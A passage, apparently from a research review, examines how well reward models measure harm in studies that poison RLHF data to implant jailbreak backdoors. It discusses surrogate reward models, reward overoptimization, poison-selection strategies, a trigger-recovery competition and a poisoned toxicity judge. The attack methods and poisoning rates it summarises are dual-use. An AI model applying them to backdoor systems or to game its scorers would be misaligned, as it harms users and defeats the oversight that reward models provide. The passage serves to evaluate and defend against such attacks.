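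The 73% figure doesn't show which kind of error is more common, and it depends on the test pairs. The same scorer might be much better at telling a refusal from a set of instructions, and much worse on replies in an unfamiliar style. Rando and Tramèr consider 73% a very strong result for a difficult dataset. They note that human annotators agree with one another relatively little, so some apparent errors are probably matters of opinion.

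### Length, style and refusals

According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), reward models trained on the Anthropic data used in many of the poisoning studies may favour longer or more politely phrased replies regardless of their content. A scorer with this bias would understate the effect of an attack that produces long, courteous instructions for a crime, and overstate the effect of one that makes the model's replies curt. The bias may also help explain why RankPoison's longer answers received a higher average clean reward.

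Using several reward models doesn't necessarily make the score more reliable. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five at a time and trained language models against the combined score. Summarisers trained for quality became too wordy, those trained for factual accuracy became too brief, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. Combining the reward models didn't prevent these problems because all the models in a combination made similar errors.

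*BiasReducer* (2026) distinguishes between preferences for length, for needless detail, and for replies that agree with the user (sycophancy). Its tests include pairs in which people prefer the shorter or less heavily formatted reply. Researchers could run a scorer on such pairs before trusting it in a poisoning study. They should probably also test for sycophancy, since a jailbreak backdoor makes a model agree to whatever the user asks, and a sycophantic scorer would partly reward this.

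Reward models can also overvalue refusals and other empty replies, as the "..." replies in Rando and Tramèr's experiment suggest. Christian and colleagues similarly found that noncommittal words such as "depends" and refusals such as "impossible" scored well as one-word answers to questions about both the best and the worst thing ever. In a poisoning study, this bias can widen the score gap between triggered and untriggered replies without any increase in harm.

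A benchmark can detect the bias towards refusal only if it includes prompts that a model ought to answer. The safety section of *RewardBench* (2024), the first benchmark for reward models, contains both prompts that call for a refusal and prompts that don't. In its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), each of the 450 safety items has one correct reply, which declines, and three incorrect replies, which comply. A reward model that preferred any refusal to any answer would do very well on these items. The best models score about 97%, which is evidence that they recognise compliance with harmful requests, but not that they would penalise needless refusals.

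### Particular words, groups and unfamiliar text

Certain words can lower a score regardless of what a reply says about them. When asked to score one-word answers to what the greatest thing ever is, a 3-billion-parameter reward model tested by Christian and colleagues gave "homosexuals" −11.31, lower than the −11.06 it gave "jihadists". They suspect that such words appear disproportionately in the rejected replies of the training data. One-word replies are unusual, and the effect may be smaller in full sentences. Still, identity terms may distort average rewards as they can distort toxicity scores.

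The same model gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code, and it scored some of them lower than a word for sexual violence. A low reward can therefore mean that text is broken rather than dangerous, as may have happened with Entezami and Naseh's largest model.

Averages can hide errors that affect particular groups. Ghazaryan and Dönmez gave reward models a choice between a continuation that matches a stereotype and one that contradicts it. Skywork-8B, a widely used model, preferred the contradicting continuation in 49% of all pairs, which looks neutral, but the figure was 36% for gender, 42% for occupation, 57% for race and 60% for religion. These biases nearly cancel over the whole test but would not cancel in a study of an attack that made a model sexist.

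Like moderation models, reward models are more accurate on some types of harm than on others. ArmoRM, the scorer that Fu and colleagues used for several of their attacks, ranked 90.5% of pairs correctly when the unsafe reply revealed dangerous information, but only 76.4% when the reply was discriminatory.

Small changes in the prompt can affect a reward model's score as much as the content of the reply does. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested INF-ORM-70B, one of the highest-ranked open reward models, on pairs of situations. When the prompt was a generic question, the model scored the more pleasant situation higher in only 42% of pairs. When the prompt asked for a pleasant situation, it did so in 69%. A researcher who scores replies with a vague or badly formatted prompt may therefore be measuring the effect of the prompt rather than the harm in the replies.

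Replies from a poisoned model may also differ from anything in the reward model's training data. This could make the scores less reliable, partly because human preferences don't always fit a single scale. People may, for example, prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that in such cases the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores depend on which replies the annotators compared. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their preference data did not come from the Llama 2 models whose replies they scored, so even a perfectly trained scorer could have been fitted to a different kind of reply.

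Experiments provide evidence of the same weakness. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested reward models on altered versions of safety items from two benchmarks and found nearly all the models fragile. *CHARM* (2025) compared the win rates implied by reward scores with those expected from people's votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and found that the reward model overvalued replies from particular language models. This bias should mostly cancel when a study compares clean and poisoned versions of one model, if poisoning doesn't change the model's style. It matters more in comparisons across many models, such as Fu and colleagues' ranking of 22.

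### What benchmark accuracy predicts

*RewardBench 2* tests reward models on 1,865 prompts covering safety, factual accuracy, mathematics and three other areas. A reward model has to pick the correct reply out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Leading models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original *RewardBench*. Whether a high score makes a reward model useful depends on what the model is used for.

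Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 replies to prompts from seven standard tests. The quality of the chosen replies correlated strongly (0.87) with the reward models' benchmark scores. But in PPO experiments with 17 reward models, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies, while some high scorers did badly because they were built from a different starting model than the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good RLHF training but not sufficient. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had found that, among top models, higher scores on the original *RewardBench* were associated with worse results after RLHF.

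A reward model that works poorly as a training signal may still measure harm well. During PPO, the policy keeps moving towards whatever the reward model overvalues, so a rare scoring error can come to dominate its replies. A clean reward model that only scores the finished policy does not change the replies in this way. Choosing the best of 16 replies is closer to what a poisoning study needs, because it ranks replies to the same prompt. But all 16 come from one model, while a poisoning study compares two models, or one model in two conditions, whose replies may differ in length and style.

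Measuring harm also depends on a different part of the scale from training. Training pushes a policy towards the highest scores, while a study of harm needs the scorer to distinguish bad replies from worse ones. When Christian and colleagues' prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, eight of their ten models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing ever, the models distinguished more finely among negative words on average, but only half did so individually, so the weakness depends partly on the prompt. They suggest that reward models may be less sensitive at the harmful end because annotators are asked which reply is better and never which is worse.

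The Ties section of *RewardBench 2* comes closer to testing whether a reward model's score works as a measurement. Its questions, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, have several equally good answers, and it checks whether the right answers score closer to one another than to the wrong ones. The model with the highest overall score got 81.2 on this section, while two models with lower overall scores got more than 90. A version for harm would check whether different refusals of the same request receive similar scores, all well above those of harmful answers.

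Benchmark rank helps somewhat in choosing a scorer. Across 24 models, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found a correlation of 0.67 between the original *RewardBench* score and accuracy on their safety pairs, but practically no correlation (−0.09) between that score and the size of a model's gender bias. A researcher can use a leaderboard to avoid scorers that often fail to recognise harm, but has to test separately for biases that might affect a particular attack.

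### Grading severity

The best argument for reward models is that they can measure degrees of harm. A yes-or-no label is the same for a vague hint and a complete set of instructions if both count as harmful, so a study that reports only an attack success rate can't show that an attack has become more dangerous after the rate reaches 100%. When Sanderson and colleagues added more poison at the SFT stage, the triggered replies received lower rewards even where the success rate stayed about the same. They conclude that the success rate alone understates the threat. The lower rewards could partly reflect a change in style, but unlike the success rate, they gave a reason to look at the replies again.

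Reference replies would make such grades easier to interpret. For each prompt, a researcher could score a plain refusal and an answer that people have already judged harmful, and then place the model's reply between them:

$$g_i=\frac{r(x_i,\text{refusal})-r(x_i,y_i^{t})}{r(x_i,\text{refusal})-r(x_i,\text{harmful answer})}$$

A value of 0 means the reply scores as well as the refusal, and a value of 1 means it scores as badly as the harmful answer. The constant $c(x_i)$ cancels in both differences, and any stretching of the scale on that prompt cancels in the ratio. The references should be about as long as the model's replies, or length bias will distort the result. If the denominator is close to zero or negative, the scorer doesn't rate the refusal clearly above the harmful answer on that prompt, and a person should judge the reply instead.

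## Can a surrogate reward model stand in for the deployed one?

Commercial developers rarely release the reward models they use to train their chatbots, so attackers and researchers both have to use surrogates. The same surrogate can work well for one and badly for the other, because an attacker needs it to be right about a small number of carefully chosen examples, while a researcher needs it to be right on average about the replies of clean and poisoned models.

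### What each kind of surrogate has to get right

In the attack that Chen and colleagues studied, the attacker looks for toxic replies that a reward model mistakenly scores highly. The attacker selects only from the surrogate's mistakes, so the attack depends on the deployed model making the same ones. Two models can agree on nearly all toxic replies and still make different mistakes, because any decent reward model gives most toxic replies a low score.

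Suppose the surrogate and the deployed model each give a high score to 2% of toxic replies, and 0.5% of toxic replies get a high score from both. The models then agree on 97% of toxic replies, but the deployed model gives a low score to three quarters of the replies that the attacker selects using the surrogate. The remaining quarter may be enough for the attacker. Only 2% of toxic replies picked at random would get a high score from the deployed model, so the surrogate makes the attacker's search about twelve times as efficient. The surrogate's usefulness to the attacker depends on the share of selected replies that the deployed model also scores highly, which accuracy on ordinary text doesn't reveal.

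A researcher's surrogate has to give the right comparison. Write $r_s$ for the surrogate and $r_d$ for the target, which may be the deployed reward model or a scale of human judgement. For replies $y$ without the trigger and $y^t$ with it, both scored against the prompt without the trigger, the two average gaps are

$$D_s=\mathbb{E}\big[r_s(x,y)-r_s(x,y^t)\big],\qquad D_d=\mathbb{E}\big[r_d(x,y)-r_d(x,y^t)\big]$$

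Detecting an attack requires the surrogate's gap $D_s$ to have the same sign as the deployed model's gap $D_d$. Ranking several attacks by severity requires the surrogate to put their gaps in the same order as the deployed model does. Errors on single replies have little effect if they don't favour one side of the comparison.

High average agreement can also hide a surrogate's failure on harmful requests. In a test set of 1,000 pairs, 950 might be everyday questions and 50 might involve polite help with a crime. A surrogate that matched the target on all the everyday pairs and none of the others would agree with it 95% of the time. But it would get every comparison backwards in a study of a jailbreak backdoor, where every test prompt is a harmful request.

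A study should check its surrogate against the deployed reward model if it claims that a developer's own monitoring would miss the attack, and against human judges if it claims that the poisoned model has become harmful. In both cases, the best evidence is a sample of replies from the study's own clean and poisoned models, scored by the surrogate and by whichever of the two it stands in for. Any researcher can pay people to judge such a sample, but only the developer can run it through the deployed reward model.

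Many studies also use a surrogate during training. A researcher who simulates a developer's PPO run without the developer's help has to get the reward from a public or home-made model. This surrogate has to push the policy in the same direction as the deployed model would, even as the policy's replies change. That is a much stronger requirement than ranking a fixed set of replies correctly.

### How far reward models agree

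Accuracy is a weak guide to how often two reward models agree. If one model ranks a share $a$ of pairs correctly and another ranks a share $b$ of the same pairs correctly, they agree on at least $a+b-1$ of the pairs and at most $1-|a-b|$. Two models with 73% accuracy, like the scorer that Rando and Tramèr used, could therefore agree on 46% to 100% of pairs. The bounds are tighter for more accurate models. The five open reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested scored the safe reply higher in 84% to 92% of pairs, so the least and most accurate of them must agree on 76% to 92%.

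Eisenstein and colleagues directly measured agreement among reward models that differed only in their random seeds, a setting that favors agreement. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The pretraining seed sets the starting weights and determines which sample of a common text collection the model sees. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, using a different seed each time, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the largest models had an average accuracy of 69.2%, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points.

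The models agreed much less about which of many replies was best. For the largest size, the share of prompts on which two reward models picked the same reply was:

| Replies to choose from | Same pretraining, different fine-tuning seed | Different pretraining seed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.0% | 81.2% | 50% |
| 8 | 63.5% | 53.6% | 12.5% |
| 16 | 54.7% | 43.6% | 6.3% |
| 32 | 46.6% | 34.5% | 3.1% |

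The first row is closest to what a researcher does when comparing two replies to a prompt and averaging over many prompts. In the last row, which is closer to the attacker's search for extreme examples, two models that differ only in their seeds usually disagree. Larger models agreed only slightly more often. With 32 replies and different pretraining seeds, agreement was 31.8% for the smallest size and 34.5% for the largest.

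It isn't always serious when reward models pick different replies, since the best few of 32 may be almost equally good. When one of the largest models picked the best of 32, it scored its picks an average of 1.71 points higher than a single random reply. Models with a different pretraining seed scored the same picks 1.38 points higher, so about four fifths of the apparent improvement was shared and the rest was specific to the model that did the selecting.

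Eisenstein and colleagues had pairs of reward models rank five summaries of each Reddit post at intervals during RLHF. The correlation between their rankings fell as training went on, particularly when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak. Agreement measured on the starting model's replies can therefore overstate agreement on the replies of a policy that has since changed, including one deliberately changed by poisoning.

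There is less evidence about reward models trained on different preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate halves of a dataset, used one to train the policy and scored the result with the other. Both scores rose, but the gap between them grew as the policy moved away from its starting point. This is a mild test because both halves came from the same collection of human judgements. Two companies' reward models also differ in their base models, annotators and instructions, so they are unlikely to agree more closely than two copies of T5 trained with different seeds, unless greater accuracy makes up for these differences.

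A different kind of scorer can also disagree with a whole family of reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their trained policies with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences, and also by prompting PaLM 2, which was not trained on them. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more cases in which further training had made the replies worse.

### A gold model and its imitations

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is trained hard against an imperfect reward model. Human labels would have been too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and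 trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored its replies with the gold model.

They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ replies and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. For both, they measured how far the resulting policy had moved from the starting one as

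$$d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

and found that these curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

The starting policy has a score of zero. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ describes the later losses. Both can depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it.

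For best-of-$n$, the distance $d$ depends only on $n$, because $\mathrm{KL}=\log n-(n-1)/n$. With $n=1{,}000$, the KL divergence is 5.91 and $d$ is 2.43. With invented coefficients of $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gold score is $2.43\times(0.8-0.49)\approx 0.76$. The gold score peaks at 0.80 when $d=\alpha/2\beta=2$, which means choosing from about 147 replies. At 60,000 replies it falls to 0.53, although the proxy's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then successfully predicted the results at 60,000.

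One question from their experiment shows how this looks in practice. Asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the policy wrote many replies, and a proxy with 12 million parameters selected among them:

| Replies to choose from | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
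| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With 30 replies to choose from, the proxy already chose a wrong answer about stirring liquid over the right one. The gold model isn't reliable either, since it scored the pothole answer above the sponge answer. Results on single questions are noisy, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions.

Gao and colleagues discuss two reasons why a high proxy score can mislead. The first is noise. If the proxy score is the gold score plus an error, and the gold score and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, replies that score 3 points above the mean on the proxy will average only 1.5 points above the mean in gold score. Harder selection still raises the gold score, but by half as much as the proxy score. The second reason is that a pattern from the training data can stop holding. For example, longer answers may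 be better up to a point, but a proxy that has learned to reward length will keep rewarding it past that point. Gao and colleagues think this second problem accounts for most of the eventual fall in the gold score.

Both problems affect an attacker who selects examples with a surrogate and a researcher who trains a victim model against a small stand-in. The more strictly the attacker selects, the more the chosen examples reflect errors specific to the surrogate. Larger proxies lost less of the gold score under heavy optimisation, so a policy trained against a small classifier may learn to exploit errors that a commercial reward model would not make. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

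The experiment probably understates how much a surrogate can differ from the deployed reward model. The proxies and the gold model all used the GPT-3 architecture, and the proxies were trained on the gold model's own labels, whereas an outside surrogate has no access to the deployed model's labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between the reward models might keep their results from applying to real settings, and that the setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

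### What later studies changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the overoptimization result to DPO and similar methods. The curve used for reinforcement learning still fitted when GPT-4's preferences replaced the gold score, and its error was half that of a quadratic. Overoptimization therefore occurs even without a separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't remove it and may have made it worse.

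Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the rewards of possible replies are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average gain from optimisation then cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

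where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. With $p=1$ for simplicity and no limit from $K$, 3,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.2 standard deviations and 300,000 allow 5.2. A hundred times as much data thus raises the ceiling by about a quarter. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise the ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

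Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and report that it explains 97% to 99% of the variation. For poisoning research, this suggests that a surrogate's reliability depends on both its accuracy and how hard someone optimises against it. A study that reports only the name of its reward model leaves out how many comparisons the model was trained on and how far the policy moved from its starting point. However, all three studies used a model as the final judge, so they show how one model's scores diverge from another's but don't measure divergence from human judgements.

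### What developers train against

Published training recipes have moved away from a single reward model. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it trained R1 on mathematics and code with fixed rules, such as checking the final answer, and added learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness in general conversation. Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 describes rewards from rules, from a language model that compares replies with a reference answer, and from a reward model trained on human preferences. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, also in 2025, with automatic checks and written rubrics that the model itself applied when comparing replies.

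A result from one small classifier is weak evidence about a reward that mixes several signals. Suppose a developer averages three signals between 0 and 1, and one of them wrongly gives a toxic reply a high score. If the reply's scores are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05, its reward is 0.35, while a polite reply with 0.9 from each signal gets 0.9, so one wrong score isn't enough to favor the toxic reply. But if the developer uses rules for mathematics and a single reward model for conversation, a toxic reply in a conversation needs a high score only from that model.

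Sanderson and colleagues go further and argue that GRPO is robust by construction to the poisoning of outside preference labels, because it uses none. In GRPO, the policy writes several replies to each prompt, a rule scores them, and training favours the replies that scored better than the rest of their group. Their argument excludes decentralised training in which untrusted computers write some of the replies.

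The argument is sound for verifiable rewards, but it doesn't apply to GRPO in general. GRPO is a method of updating the policy, and it works as easily with scores from a learned reward model as with scores from a rule. DeepSeek used both for R1. Training without preference labels can also still be attacked, since *Backdoors in RLVR* reports an attack through other training data when rewards are verifiable. The argument does show that results on flipped preference labels, such as Rando and Tramèr's 5%, have no direct counterpart where a rule gives the reward.

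Toxicity results don't carry over easily to rule-based rewards either. A rule that checks only whether a sum is right gives a correct answer the same reward with or without an insult, whereas a hate-speech classifier would penalise the insult.

### Testing the claim that the reward model doesn't matter

Chen and colleagues make the strongest claim for transfer. They write that the vulnerability holds "irrespective of the reward model" and that a covert compromise is "potentially inevitable" when developers train on user prompts. Their evidence is that the generation attack raised toxicity when each of three small classifiers served as the victim's reward model, though the increase with the sentiment classifier was small enough to be noise.

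Even if the attack clearly worked on three reward models drawn at random from all those in use, that result would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with failure on as many as 63% of them, since $0.37^3\approx 0.05$. Chen and colleagues instead chose their three from public text classifiers, and none is a reward model trained on human comparisons of chatbot replies.

The surrogate was also closely related to the victim in the main experiments. Both were RoBERTa networks with similar tasks, and they probably shared their pretraining. Shared pretraining made reward models agree more in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment. Success in these conditions doesn't show that an attacker could guess the mistakes of a reward model that a company built from its own language model and annotators' choices. Chen and colleagues tried the other two classifiers only on their smallest policy,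 so the Llama 2 result comes from a single reward model.

Chen and colleagues are more cautious in the body of the paper than in the abstract. They note that prompts that draw toxic, highly rewarded replies with one reward model and base model may not do so with others, which is why they developed the generation attack. In discussing limitations, they say that success depends on how well the reward model detects toxicity, and that stronger base models might require many more prompts.

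A reasonable argument for using a surrogate is that no existing reward model recognises every toxic text, so each must give some toxic text a high reward. This is very likely true, but it isn't enough for an attack to work. The attacker also has to find such text without access to the model, the policy has to write something similar during training, and the reward has to be high enough, often enough, to change the policy's behaviour. A better reward model makes each of these steps harder, but not impossible.

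An experiment with a surrogate can therefore show that an attack is possible without showing how large its effect would be on a deployed model. If a sound measurement shows that poisoned prompts changed a model trained against a hate-speech classifier, then this kind of training process can be poisoned, and a developer with a similar process has a reason to test its own. This is true even though the classifier is small. But to conclude that "1% of the prompts would triple the toxicity of a commercial chatbot", the surrogate would have to match the deployed reward model in strength and in the kinds of mistakes it makes, and nobody outside the company can check that.

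The size of an effect can also depend on the victim model, and experiments on small models sometimes understate it. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned both the fine-tuning data and the reward model's preferences, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 resisted the attack entirely after PPO, while larger models kept the backdoor.

Researchers without access to a deployed model can still learn about the size of an attack's effect by repeating the attack against reward models of several sizes. Gao and colleagues found that the coefficients of their curves changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, which let them predict the peak gold score for other sizes. If a poisoning attack's effect shrank steadily as the reward model improved, a large effect with a small classifier would be a poor guide to commercial systems. If the effect stayed level over a hundredfold range of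 sizes, the claim that the reward model doesn't matter would have much better support than results from three classifiers can provide.

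## What happens when the scorer is not independent of the attack?

Many of a scorer's mistakes cancel out when a study compares a clean model with a poisoned one, but they may not if the mistakes and the attack have a common source. This can happen if the scorer helped choose the poisoned data, if it learned from the same data as the victim's reward model, if someone searched for whatever changes its score, or if an attacker poisoned the scorer itself.

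### Choosing text on which two scorers disagree

For their selection attack, Chen and colleagues kept prompts for which a toxicity classifier flagged GPT-2's reply as toxic and a surrogate reward model accepted it. The attack requires the surrogate to have missed real toxicity, but this test would also keep prompts with harmless replies that the classifier wrongly flagged and the surrogate rightly accepted.

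How often this happens depends on how common toxic replies are. Suppose both scorers have a sensitivity $s$ of 0.85 and a specificity $c$ of 0.95 (invented figures), and that their errors are independent. A toxic reply gets through if the classifier catches it and the surrogate misses it, which has a probability of $0.85\times0.15=0.1275$. For a harmless reply the probability is $0.05\times0.95=0.0475$. If a share $p$ of all replies are toxic, then

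$$\Pr(\text{toxic}\mid\text{selected})=\frac{p\,s(1-s)}{p\,s(1-s)+(1-p)\,c(1-c)}$$

| Toxic share of all replies | Toxic replies selected, per 10,000 | Harmless replies selected, per 10,000 | Toxic share of the selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64 | 451 | 12% |
| 50% | 638 | 238 | 73% |

At 5%, about seven in eight of the selected replies are not toxic. The classifier alone would have done much better, since 47% of the replies it flags are toxic. Adding the surrogate lowers that figure because the surrogate is usually right, so when the two disagree, the classifier is probably wrong.

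Real scorers share some errors, and the effect depends on which errors they share. If both miss the same veiled insults, and disagreements on toxic replies halve, the toxic share of the selection falls from 12% to 7% in the first row and from 73% to 57% in the second. If they instead wrongly flag the same harmless mentions of a minority group, and disagreements on harmless replies halve, the shares rise to 22% and 84%. If both kinds of disagreement shrink by the same factor, the shares stay the same, but the attacker finds fewer texts.

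Using a separate classifier for the final scoring reduces the measurement error. The classifier that selected the replies rates all of them as toxic, because it selected them on that basis. A third scorer with the same error rates and independent errors would flag 15% of the selection in the first row, and correcting for its known error rates recovers the true 12%. The same reasoning applies to the trained model. If training on the false alarms gives the model a harmless habit that the selecting classifier scores as toxic, the attack will look successful under that classifier but mostly not under an unrelated one.

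Chen and colleagues don't name the toxicity classifier they used for selection, so readers can't tell whether it was the same BERT model that scored the finished models. One of their tests suggests that the selection included many mistakes. When they gave the selected prompts to other base models, the replies still earned high rewards but were less toxic than those elicited by the generation attack. We would expect this if some of GPT-2's replies had been misclassified as toxic or were toxic only by chance, although the other models may also respond differently from GPT-2.

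The defence that Chen and colleagues propose relies on the same kind of disagreement. A developer would recheck highly rewarded replies with several reward models and drop from training any reply that at least one of them classifies as harmful. With the error rates above, 5% toxicity and one extra scorer, the developer would drop about 52 of every 1,000 replies, 45 of them harmless. This is a small loss for a developer, since the filter removes roughly six of the seven or eight toxic replies that the main reward model had let through. But because most of the dropped replies are harmless, the fact that a reply was dropped is poor evidence that it is toxic.

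Fu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to write their poisoned data and, later, to check for side effects. If GPT-4o-mini favours its own style, the check would understate the damage. This possibility is worth taking seriously because, in a hand check by Baumgärtner and colleagues, PaLM 2 agreed with people somewhat more often on replies it had written itself.

### An attacker with the researchers' own scorer

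Rando and Tramèr used their own clean reward model to test how much an attacker could gain from an unusually good way of selecting which pairs to poison. This "oracle" attacker flips the labels only on the pairs where the clean model's scores for the harmless and harmful replies differ most. The table shows how often the poisoned 7B reward models still ranked triggered pairs correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

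| Share of data poisoned | Random choice | Oracle choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 43.7% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.0% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 29.1% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.1% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 26.9% |

The oracle does worse than random selection at a 0.5% poisoning rate, better at 3%, and about the same from 4% up. Rando and Tramèr call the two attacks very close, which seems fair. The 9-point gap at 3% is too large to result from the choice of test pairs, but each figure comes from a single trained model. The 13B reward model reached 29.5% with random poisoning at the same rate, so the 38.2% may well be the outlier.

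This comparison is trustworthy even though the researchers' scorer chose the poison, because the correct rankings came from people's original labels. Rando and Tramèr also tried oracle selection on the full pipeline, where a clean 7B reward model scored the replies, and the scorer's link to the attack could matter there. Some of that model's widest margins presumably come from style rather than harm. Poison chosen by those margins would teach the policy to write in a style that the scorer rates poorly, and the reward gap would grow without the replies becoming more harmful.

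### Scorers that learned from the victim's data

Even with random poisoning, Rando and Tramèr's scorer is closely related to the victim's reward model. Both start from Llama 2 7B, and the scorer was trained on the unpoisoned version of the same conversations. This makes sense because a scorer trained on similar prompts should judge them better than one trained on something else. But the two models will also have learned similar quirks, and those quirks influence the policy during training.

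To see how, write the clean scorer's reward as $u+e$, where $u$ is what careful judges would give the reply and $e$ is a quirk it shares with the victim's reward model. Without the trigger, the victim's reward model favours high values of $u+e$. If the poison has reversed it completely, it favours low values when the trigger is present. With bars for averages and $t$ for triggered replies, the measured gap is

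$$D=(\bar u-\bar u^{\,t})+(\bar e-\bar e^{\,t})$$

The first difference is the harm the study wants to measure. The second will usually be positive too, because PPO has pushed $e$ up on one side and down on the other, so the gap overstates the attack. A scorer with unrelated errors would also be inaccurate, but training would not have pushed its errors in a particular direction. The replies of "..." without the trigger and "Sure thing!" with it look like effects of the shared error, though only rescoring them could confirm it. The finding that a backdoor exists at 5% poisoning holds despite the shared error, because some of the replies printed for that setting plainly endorse violence.

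Eisenstein and colleagues warn of the same danger in their own study, where the errors of their T5 evaluator might be correlated with those of the reward models under test. They therefore added PaLM 2 as a second judge, showed it each pair of replies in both orders, took eight answers per order and used the majority answer. They also point out that the two reward models Bai and colleagues trained on separate halves of a dataset shared the same pretraining data, so that test may understate how far a policy has exploited its reward model.

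Test prompts can also link the scorer to the attack. Chen and colleagues took their test prompts from the same Jigsaw collection as their BERT scorer's training data, so the scorer may already have been trained to label some of them toxic. The generation attack encourages poisoned models to repeat their prompts, in which case the scorer may be rating text it has memorised. The overlap would hardly matter if the models wrote something new. Test prompts from another source would have ruled it out.

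### A competition to lower the score

People sometimes optimise directly against a scorer. Participants were asked to do this in a 2024 competition at IEEE SaTML, a machine-learning security conference. Teams received five Llama 2 7B chatbots, each with a different hidden trigger implanted by poisoning 25% of the preference data (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024, *Competition Report*). For each chatbot, they had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that makes its replies as harmful as possible when added to any question.

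The organisers measured harmfulness with a public clean reward model. They gave it each question without the added string, together with the chatbot's reply. An entry's score was the sum of its average rewards over the five chatbots, and the lowest total won. Teams could use the reward model without limit while searching for strings. The organisers then ran the final strings on about 2,300 private questions and scored the replies with the same reward model.

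| Chatbot | No added string | Random strings | Implanted trigger | Winning team's string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.74 | −0.50 | −12.02 | −6.98 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 2.38 | −7.14 | −6.97 |
| 3 | 1.86 | 0.59 | −5.88 | −5.65 |
| 4 | 3.18 | 0.80 | −5.18 | −7.09 |
| 5 | 1.77 | 0.93 | −7.52 | −6.73 |

Of the twelve valid entries, the best had a total score of −33.4, compared with −37.7 for the implanted triggers and 12.0 with nothing added. The winning team thus achieved about 91% of the drop that the real triggers cause. Some of a drop can occur without any search, since random strings lowered the first chatbot's average by more than 3 points. The figures for random strings come from a separate set of 500 questions and are averaged over five strings per chatbot.

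The fourth chatbot shows that searching for the best score can produce a string that beats the real trigger. The trigger was "ILoveAppleJuice", and the runner-up found it exactly, scoring −5.18. The winning team's string shares no token with the trigger and scored better, at −7.09. Rando and colleagues write that this was the only submission to beat an implanted trigger, but their leaderboard lists another, at −6.02 on the same chatbot, which puts the correct answer third. They had told teams that the trigger's score was not meant as an upper bound, so the winners broke no rule, but a developer trying to learn how someone had tampered with the model would much rather have the runner-up's string.

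The winning string may really draw worse replies than the backdoor does. The team had searched for strings that make the chatbot's standard refusal less likely, so it may have found an ordinary jailbreak. This particular reward model may also score the replies too low, for example because they are broken or oddly formatted. The reward model was never given the added strings, so a string could exploit its errors only through the chatbot's replies, which is harder but still possible. A search that keeps whichever string lowers the average score will favor strings that exploit scoring errors as well as strings that cause real harm, as happened with Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models.

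The organisers banned strings that always draw the same harmful sentence, which would have been the easiest way to exploit the scorer, and they kept the final questions private. Private questions help detect a string that works only on the questions a team has practised on, but not one that works only on this reward model. To detect the latter, a second reward model or a few human judges would have had to score the finalists' replies. The exact recovery of "ILoveAppleJuice" needs no such check, because anyone can compare the recovered string with the original.

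### A poisoned judge

The scorers discussed so far were imperfect, but no attacker had tampered with them. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when an attacker corrupts the evaluator's training data. According to the abstract, with 10% of that data poisoned, toxicity judges classified toxic prompts as non-toxic 89% of the time.

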